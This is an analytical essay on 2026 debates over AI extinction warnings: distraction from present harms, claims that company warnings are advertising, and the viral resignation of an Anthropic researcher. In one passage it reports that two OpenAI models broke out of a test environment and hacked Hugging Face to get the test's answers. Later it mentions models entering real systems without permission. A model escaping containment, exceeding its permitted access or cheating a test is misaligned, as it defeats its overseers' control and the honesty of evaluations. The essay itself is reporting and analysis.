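None of the experiments tested legislators or funders, whose attention is scarce. A committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to loss of control can't use it to examine welfare algorithms, and a foundation that funds one cause has less money for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to institutions'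 agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

Governments' actions are mixed evidence on whether concern about extreme risks pushes out other concerns about AI. It did not in President Biden's order of October 2023, which covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. At Bletchley Park that week, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects connected with catastrophe, and only one was on matters such as fairness and democracy. A House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Britain's AI institute dropped bias from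 its work in 2025, but by then ministers had stopped talking about extinction.

Work on AI's present harms also continued to receive funding. On the day the summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on issues such as workers' rights and democracy in the age of AI. Donors now give AI safety far more than that every year, but they didn't necessarily divert the money from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving might otherwise have spent it on malaria or farm animals.

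The causes Lennard mentioned did not obviously suffer either. Seven weeks after her article, and after much news about extinction, voters approved almost every local measure to restrict data centres. Campaigners had put many of these measures on the ballot before the alarm began, and nobody knows how the votes would have gone without it. ControlAI could run a better test on legislators by choosing at random which of them to approach first and counting how often each group asked ministers about biased algorithms over the following year.

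## Whether AI companies' warnings are advertising

Lennard is suspicious of AI executives, but experiments on readers can't settle why the executives issue such warnings. Companies don't usually tell reporters that their next product might kill everybody, so many critics conclude that talk of extinction must be good for business. It sometimes is, but the companies' behaviour gives little support to the idea that they made up the fear to sell AI.

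### From the Senate to the July letter

The table lists the main warnings from AI companies between May 2023 and July 2026. It is based on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Warning or request |
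| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to the Senate | Lawmakers should limit the risks with federal licences and outside audits |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | An international agency for superintelligence should focus on existential risk |
| May 2023 | Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis | Signed the one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 2025 | Altman | Compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project |
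| January 2026 | Amodei | "Humanity needs to wake up" |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | AI already writes most of the company's code, and the world has no tools for pacing such progress |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | The American government should help to develop those tools |

Altman seemed reluctant to discuss extinction at the Senate hearing. When Richard Blumenthal suggested that Altman's old warning had been about jobs, Altman talked about jobs. He named his worst fear only after Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, pointed out that he had not done so. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". If he had been using extinction to advertise, he would probably have mentioned it then.

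*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the last item in the table, asks the US for a way to pace AI. It came out on 28 July with signatures from 1,134 AI staff (Stan, 2026) and had 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories saw "a real risk" that AI development would speed up until nobody could understand or control the results. The letter does not mention extinction or ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself. Some signatories wrote blunter comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the competition "a deadly race" that companies and countries had to slow down together in order to survive.

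Just before the letter, OpenAI disclosed an accident in which two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected the break-in and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it with its own models, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of candour, but it was also too embarrassing to make a good publicity stunt. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed bad security. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards, and its engineers had left a route to the internet open by mistake.

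### How a warning could sell the product

According to the advertising argument, a technology that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful, and investors and customers pay more for technology they believe is powerful. An AI company therefore gains when people believe its technology could kill everyone. Some critics add that this is why the companies issue the warnings.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the risks can be real and the warnings can still sell AI, "intentional or not". He argues that AI is so expensive that the investment pays off only if people use it for nearly everything, so companies have to persuade them that it is astonishingly good. A warning that AI could wipe out civilisation also suggests that it can handle everyday tasks such as work emails.

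Ball takes a similar view. He doubts that the warnings are "purely cynical marketing ploys" and thinks many of the people who make them are sincere, but says alarm can still become a kind of salesmanship. In a later essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he accuses the industry of promoting a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us. He thinks people in the industry now believe this myth themselves, while journalists assume that the makers of a technology know best what it will do.

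Meredith Whittaker cares more about who controls AI than about how companies sell it. Google pushed her out in 2019, partly because she organised employees against a Pentagon contract. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, she told Fast Company that his alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats, and discussed how workers could resist the harms of technology from inside. She thinks a story about machines taking over is convenient for the companies because it leaves out the people who own the machines.

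Emily Bender, the linguist who had mocked the extinction statement, disputes that AI is as powerful as the companies say. In May 2026 she told the BBC that the warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Unlike Serazio's, her version of the argument depends on the companies overstating AI's power. It has held up less well, because a month before she spoke Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find new vulnerabilities in decades-old software.

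Warnings about a particular model fit the advertising argument better than warnings about superintelligence, because customers can buy the model. Quanta Magazine (2026) gives the example of GPT-4's system card, a document in which a company describes a model's training and failures. The card included a story in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari has since retold. OpenAI left out the prompts and the help that people had given the model. Quanta calls such stories perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy" and notes that companies publish system cards voluntarily. That was true in 2023, but California now requires the largest developers to report on new models.

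### Where the argument runs into trouble

A technology can be powerful without being useful. A vial of smallpox could kill millions of people but has no commercial value. A firm that wants help with its emails needs software that follows instructions, and the extinction claim is that AI will one day stop following them.

Investors also have to think about what governments will do if they believe the warning. Suppose that a warning makes a company worth 10% more for as long as it can sell its product, but also adds a probability *p* that governments will ban the product and make the shares worthless. The company breaks even when

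1.1 × (1 − *p*) = 1, or *p* ≈ 9%.

Few investors in 2023 can have thought a ban very likely. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a bill in the Senate proposed one, and industry leaders feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. The same warning could therefore have helped an AI company's business in 2023 and hurt it in 2026.

Altman's tone changed in roughly the way this predicts. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 list already described him as growing more optimistic, and in April 2026 he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". He may also have become less worried, or have been reacting to the recent firebombing of his house. That month Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, also asked industry leaders to tone down their language, according to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo,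 2026).

Warnings about jobs provide another test. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. A year later Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) found the two companies disagreeing. Chris Olah, an Anthropic founder, told a Vatican conference that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", while Altman thought a jobs apocalypse unlikely. By the end of June Amodei had softened his warnings too, and Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) linked the change to the companies' expected share sales and to public hostility to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* was sarcastic about the timing.

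If that cynical reading is right, the executives thought frightening people would hurt a share sale, whereas the advertising argument implies that it would help. But a forecast of unemployment is different from a forecast of extinction, and Amodei kept warning about losing control of AI. He signed the July letter, and in September, two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he published an essay on the risks.

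People who sell AI don't seem to think that fear helps them do it. In an April 2026 memo to staff, quoted by Platformer, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. She said OpenAI's positive message would win. At the time Anthropic was reporting annualised revenue of $30 billion and OpenAI $25 billion, though the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic's reputation for fear had evidently not driven customers away.

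AI companies' paid advertisements are cheerful. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and of empowering entrepreneurs. In some, AI organises a book club or helps with a eulogy. The leaders of the largest technology companies have also mostly played the danger down. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In The New Yorker in 2023, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and has gained enormously from the boom, compared AI to a microwave oven. These companies need investors too, so their leaders' statements count against the possible reply that commercials are meant for consumers and warnings of apocalypse for investors.

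### Fear before there was a product

Altman published his warning about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, in a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1*. OpenAI was founded that December and sold nothing until 2020. In June 2015 he told an audience that AI would probably end the world, though some "great companies" would come first. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also reports that he said he might spend $100 billion on AI safety research if he were President Obama.

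This rules out the idea that Altman invented the fear to promote ChatGPT, but it doesn't rule out every financial motive, because he was already looking for money for a laboratory. In an email to Elon Musk that May, made public in their later lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He gave the same reasons in private as in public, which suggests sincerity. But Musk already feared AI, having said the year before that building it was "summoning the demon", and he then paid for much of OpenAI's early work.

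Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, although that paper was not about extinction. By its own account, Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. This caution put the company at a disadvantage, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous.

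Some employees have risked their own money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI let him keep the shares after the agreements became public. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic used similar clauses and backed off only after people had criticised OpenAI for them. A company that saw its employees' alarm as free publicity would have little reason to buy their silence, but these clauses were about criticism of the company, and an employee who signed one could still say that AI in general might kill everyone.

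Resigning over safety isn't always a sacrifice. Fortune (2026) counts Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, among the earlier insiders whose departures drew attention to the danger. He resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over safety and within weeks started Safe Superintelligence, a company that investors soon valued in the billions.

### Rules that shut out competitors

Critics also argue that the companies warn of catastrophe because they want regulation, which would burden smaller companies more. Complying with a law costs about the same whatever a company's size. If safety tests and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue, and half for one with $20 million. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

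The licences that Altman requested in 2023 could have worked like this. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, is a poor example because it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Amodei pointed this out when he replied to such criticism that month, and noted that Anthropic had backed the exemption. Anthropic does gain something, because its rivals must now do what it was already doing, but those rivals are Google and OpenAI rather than start-ups. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed.

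Anthropic has since called for stricter rules. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems. A stricter law for those systems would burden Anthropic and its largest competitors most. Anthropic's request for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which Willison quotes, is more obviously self-interested. Distillation means training a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one, and Anthropic's models are among the most expensive. The company denies ever asking for a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

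OpenAI's conduct is hard to square with the argument that its warnings were meant to bring about strict rules. It asked for licensing in 2023, but it also spent a lot of money opposing such rules, lobbying against SB 1047 and for a weaker AI Act in Europe. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm recklessly or intentionally.

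AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* suggests that the industry wanted weak rules all along. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and praised the voluntary commitments AI companies had made in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. On this account, the companies were more comfortable talking about distant catastrophe than about biased software. AlgorithmWatch doubts that the companies planned this together, and thinks they saw that the story worked. Other causes may matter more, since France and Germany were trying to protect their own AI companies that winter.

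Critics can't easily argue that the same company wants people frightened enough to pass burdensome laws and also wants them to settle for promises. The July letter doesn't fit either theory very well. A slowdown at the frontier would hold back the leading companies first and give smaller ones time to catch up, and the signatories asked for government action instead of offering a promise.

### Sincere warnings that happen to pay

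AI companies can profit from warnings they sincerely believe. Anthropic's founders say that someone will build dangerous AI, so it should be people who take the danger seriously. If they are right about the danger, their company has a reason to exist, and researchers who share their fears have a reason to work there. Investors who don't share those fears may still like the staff and the products. A founder who thought AI harmless would have started an ordinary software company, and one who thought it certain to kill everyone would probably not have started a company at all.

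The distinction helps in judging whether the speakers are honest, but less in judging whether they are right. Anthropic's employees are people who found the argument for Anthropic convincing, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is correct. Ball goes further and says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. This seems too strong, because they also see systems that outsiders haven't seen. Ball's claim would also apply to the many employees of Meta and Nvidia who think the danger is exaggerated.

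Critics often treat the companies' actions as proof of insincerity. In July 2026 outside reviewers graded nine AI companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute, and existential safety was the weakest category, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grading was unlikely to be lenient. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that the company was discarding a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Someone who really feared extinction might still have dropped the promise, reasoning that if one company pauses, less careful ones will overtake it. But this reasoning can excuse nearly anything, so sincere and cynical executives can behave the same way for years.

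### Why insiders persuade

People give more weight to a seller's criticism of a product than to the seller's praise. In an experiment published in 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about the powers of the courts. A convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

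Some arithmetic shows why this is reasonable. Suppose that a listener puts the chance that AI is extremely dangerous at 10%, or odds of one to nine, and expects an executive to issue a warning 80% of the time if it is. If warnings hurt the company, an executive would rarely issue one about a safe product, say 10% of the time. After a warning, the odds are

1/9 × 0.8/0.1 = 8/9, a probability of 47%.

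If warnings sell AI, the executive might issue one 60% of the time even when the product is safe. Then the odds are

1/9 × 0.8/0.6 = 4/27, a probability of 13%.

Whether the warnings are advertising should matter even to people who don't care about Altman's character, because it affects how much his warnings should count. It also helps explain how people who distrust AI executives can think their extinction warnings sincere, as about half did in the Politico poll. People can believe a damaging admission from someone they don't generally trust. Bernie Sanders told the BBC that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were saying this.

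By the same logic, a junior employee who resigns should persuade people more than a chief executive who warns and stays, because the executive keeps his shares. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic that September, wrote in his resignation post that the fear among people building AI was "not a marketing stunt". His warning reached far more people than the July letter had.

### The movement turns on Anthropic

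Sacks accused donors of manufacturing the alarm and Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Together, these accusations make the AI safety movement look like publicity for Anthropic. The movement and the company do have close ties. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million the next year. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic.

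On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the charity also said Anthropic warned about such AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's warnings are advertising, since the danger and the selling point are the same. But American law requires companies to tell investors about risks, so Anthropic would have included some of the warnings whatever its motives.

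Many of the movement's best-known figures signed, including Dan Hendrycks, Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and Andrea Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI takes money from Tallinn. Geoffrey Irving also signed, a few months after Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to his organisation. If the movement existed to serve Anthropic, its leaders would not have attacked the company just before the largest share sale in history. These grantees would probably have kept quiet if their donors controlled what they said. The statement doesn't represent the whole movement, many of whose members work at Anthropic or expect donations from its employees.

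Like the pause letter, the statement leaves out extinction, so people who reject the claim that AI will kill everyone could sign it. Émile Torres did, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Hendrycks has advised Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded it. Someone who judges warnings by who profits from them could just as easily conclude that the movement works for Musk.

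The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Investors were willing to buy shares in a company whose head had spent years warning that its technology might end in catastrophe, but they had also seen its revenue, which is a simpler reason to buy than the warnings.

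## The resignation of September 2026 that drew a mass audience

On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and almost unknown outside the industry. He had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied at Cambridge and worked as a biostatistician. He then spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Johnston (2026) reported in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the posts had 173 million views by 25 September.

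### What Coxon and his colleagues wrote

Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, which is the weak form of the extinction claim with a date attached. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

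He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He had worked there for only about four months, so he may not have had time to see much.

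Leaving cost him his Anthropic shares, because staff must stay six months before they own any and he left after four. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he had just accused of recklessness, so his warning could have cost him money too.

That night Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

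Hubinger's number is less extreme than it looks beside Coxon's date. Suppose that the chance is exactly 10% over ten years and that the danger is the same in each of them. The chance of extinction in the 4.3 years between Coxon's posts and the end of 2030 would then be

1 − 0.9⁰·⁴³ ≈ 4%.

Hubinger said "more than" 10%, which would raise this figure. But he also called the risk from current models low. He worried mainly about later systems that can improve themselves, which would shift the danger towards the end of the decade. The State of AI noted that most headlines omitted this caveat. Someone who read the two men's posts together could easily have concluded that Anthropic's expert saw a one-in-ten chance of everybody dying by 2030.

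### Three weeks in September

Coxon gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. By the next day he had a Wikipedia article. He gave interviews to WIRED, Time and others, PBS carried the story, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought his might be the first such warning to reach a mainstream audience.

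The view counts below come from Axios, Forlini, Johnston and the software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

| When | Views of Coxon's posts |
| --- | --- |
| 9 September | over 115 million |
| About 36 hours after he posted | 142 million |
| Afternoon of 10 September | over 150 million |
| 13 September | 169 million |
| 25 September | 173 million |

X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, and can count the same person more than once. Fortune (2026) was therefore wrong to say that the posts had reached more than 100 million *people* overnight. Many of the views must also have come from people who scrolled past or live outside the United States.

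Members of Congress reacted within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, renewed his call for a kill switch, and Bernie Sanders invited senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Ted Cruz's response was surprising because he had attacked President Biden's order on AI and was one of the Senate's loudest advocates of beating China. He called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails, Axios reported.

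*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the political response as immediate and bipartisan in a way that no earlier warning had matched. Coxon greatly amplified the alarm, but some of the response had already begun. Sanders had announced his ban on superintelligence five days earlier, and Alex Sobel introduced his bill in London on 8 September, before Coxon posted. Sam Altman and OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had also published worries about the technology in the previous few days.

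City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported Anthropic's first response, in which a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, then wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman and Elon Musk joined him in supporting the development of ways to pace AI, as more than 1,100 AI employees had requested in July.

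All three men run competing companies, and supporting a future means of slowing down does not commit any of them to slowing down now. Paddo read Amodei's essay as a plan to keep building. He concluded that Amodei and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts, only about what someone who accepts them should do, which Coxon thought was to leave.

President Trump, by contrast, posted within two weeks of the resignation that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. This didn't strictly contradict his post, since a president can want companies to check their products without believing that the products might take over.

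The accord's name is confusing because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order did not change the legal definition. Officially, the term now covers spam filters as well as the kind of machine that believers say could kill everyone, so pollsters who ask Americans about superintelligence will need to specify which meaning they intend.

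### Three resignations, three audiences

Two researchers with more senior jobs had already resigned in much the same way. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, and Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research. Lichtenberg compared how many people saw their posts.

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resigned | May 2024, from OpenAI | February 2026, from Anthropic | September 2026, from Anthropic |
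| Best-known words | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | "Gambling with our lives" |
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | 142 million in about 36 hours |

It is tempting to look for a cause that was a hundred times stronger in Coxon's case, but posts don't spread in proportion to their causes. Suppose that X first shows a post to 100,000 people, and that each viewer, by sharing it or replying, brings in *R* new viewers on average. The total audience is

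100,000 × (1 + *R* + *R*² + …) = 100,000 ÷ (1 − *R*).

A million people see the post if *R* is 0.9, ten million if it is 0.99, and a hundred million if it is 0.999. So an 11% increase in people's readiness to share a post can multiply its audience by a hundred. Real posts don't follow this pattern exactly, because newspapers bring in new viewers and the supply of people eventually runs out. Still, almost any plausible difference between the three resignations could explain the gap in their audiences, and the view counts can't show which one it was.

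Leike complained about one company's priorities. Sharma said the danger came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of crises, as quoted by armageddonprose in *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*. Coxon's wording was more frightening than either, telling readers that they might be dead in about four years. But Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article was at least as blunt in 2023, and reporters at the White House laughed at it. Blunt wording may help far more when the audience is ready for it.

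Coxon also had support from colleagues. Hubinger and Marks backed him within hours, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for corporate communications staff, argues that these colleagues caused Anthropic more trouble than Coxon did. Newport, a sceptical computer scientist, makes a similar point in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He had heard such claims from former employees before, and was more shocked that current ones agreed.

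This explanation depends on the order of events. If the posts already had tens of millions of views when Hubinger replied, his reply can't have caused their initial spread, though it may have kept the story in the news. X has the hourly view counts that would settle this.

X could also say how much its own software contributed. The platform recommends posts to people who don't follow the writer, and Lichtenberg notes that a lucky early boost may lead to further ones. X has also changed its recommendation software since 2024, which makes Leike's figure harder to compare with the later ones. Musk owns X and runs a competitor of both companies Coxon accused, so he had a possible motive to help the posts spread, but none of the reports on the episode gives evidence that he did.

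Coxon told WIRED that it was "basically a question of timing", and pointed to AI systems that had recently escaped from test environments. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their tests. Forlini thinks the break-in at Hugging Face gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Leike and Sharma had no such example to cite.

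The incidents weren't enough by themselves to draw this much attention. The July letter came out just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, yet it attracted far less attention than Coxon did. But the letter did not mention extinction, and none of its signatories had to resign. If the incidents mattered, they probably made people readier to believe a blunter and more personal warning.

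### Anger at data centres

Lichtenberg favours the explanation that Coxon's audience was already angry. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, few people had an opinion about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. In separate tracking polls, the news site Heatmap, the polling firm Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition.

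By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, a larger share than oppose a local nuclear plant. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed the industry, but over the summer they moved to pause or restrict it. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

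Higher power bills make people less inclined to defend the companies involved, though they are no reason to believe that AI will kill everyone. One reader of Newport's essay, who works in a creative job, shows how people can combine these complaints. The reader had been angry for a year and a half and did not remember humanity voting for its own erasure, artists voting for the theft of their work, or anyone voting for data centres.

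The dates do not fit Lichtenberg's account neatly. Sharma resigned in February 2026, just as opinion was turning, and had a much smaller audience than Leike, who resigned in 2024, when hardly anyone was tracking opposition to data centres. Sharma's count covers only two days, so the real gap may be narrower. Even so, the audience for a safety resignation had not grown since Leike's, despite rising anger at the industry.

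A better test is who became more worried about extinction. Opposition to data centres crosses party lines, so if that anger had spread Coxon's message, conservatives should have become more worried too. In YouGov's polls, conservatives were no more worried than in 2023, while liberals were much more worried. Trump's dismissal of such fears may have kept conservatives from worrying more, but either way, anger at data centres did not automatically lead to fear of extinction.

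X traced the anger to China. It said its safety team had found a Chinese network of 200,000 fake accounts, 200 of which had posted attacks on American data centres. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, looked for those posts and found 59 accounts that had posted 90 times over a few days in January. Nobody had liked, shared or answered any of the posts, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Propaganda with so little reach can't have turned a majority of Americans against data centres.

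### How to tell a cascade from its rivals

Lichtenberg also considers an availability cascade, which he notes can start with a trivial event. He points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed in 2006 how much luck can affect what becomes popular. They invited more than 14,000 people to listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the songs. The researchers divided the rest into eight separate groups, and each person could see how often earlier visitors in the same group had downloaded each song. Hits were bigger in these groups than among people who saw no download counts, and a song that did well in one group could do badly in another. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best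 songs seldom flopped and the worst seldom became hits. Nobody can rerun the spread of Coxon's posts to see whether they would draw a mass audience again.

Johnston thinks a "preference cascade" began after the resignation. In such a cascade, people keep a view to themselves because they expect others to disapprove. Once a few speak up, it becomes safer for others to do so, and public opinion can appear to change overnight while private beliefs stay the same. Coxon's remark about colleagues who were more frightened in private fits this explanation well, as does how quickly Hubinger and Marks replied. The explanation may also fit some members of Congress, but it is harder to apply to the general public, who had long been able to admit their fear safely in anonymous polls.

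The explanations predict different changes in individuals, so the best evidence would be a survey of the same people in June, August and late September. If the incidents changed minds, worry should have risen by August, before anyone had heard of Coxon. If people were copying one another, worry should have jumped in September, mostly among those who knew least about AI and had seen many friends share the posts. If there was a preference cascade, people's anonymous answers should hardly have changed, while their willingness to raise the subject at work rose sharply. If the cause was anger, opponents of data centres should have changed their answers more than other people with the same politics.

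Researchers could test the remaining possibilities by showing people Coxon's posts with or without Hubinger's reply, and with a count of either 900 or 173 million views. Comparing the groups' responses would measure how much Hubinger's confirmation and the posts' apparent popularity each influenced people.

The available polls offer only hints. Blue Rose Research found that AI's salience among the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year, though that could still be a small increase if salience had barely risen that year. Answers to broad questions about AI hardly changed over the same period. The resignation seems to have drawn more attention to AI without changing opinions much, except among liberals. Widespread coverage would have that effect with or without a cascade.

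### Who promoted Coxon, and who attacked him

Coxon planned some of the publicity, since he gave a newspaper the story in advance, but it is less clear how much help he had. On 24 September Pirate Wires, which had written harshly about effective altruism's donors, reported that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking his interviews. The firm represents many prominent AI safety advocates. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. According to the publication's summary, which a user called SmokingJoe copied to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon going public.

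If this is right, Coxon gave a false answer to a fair question, and at least one firm knew in advance. RedState, a conservative site, treated it as proven in an article titled *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). But the claim rests on anonymous sources, and booking interviews for someone who is already famous is ordinary work for such a firm. The claim about Soares is more serious because it implies planning.

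Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and thinks the extinction claim is mistaken, looked into Coxon's past. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. The college had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point", because the records no longer seem to be public.

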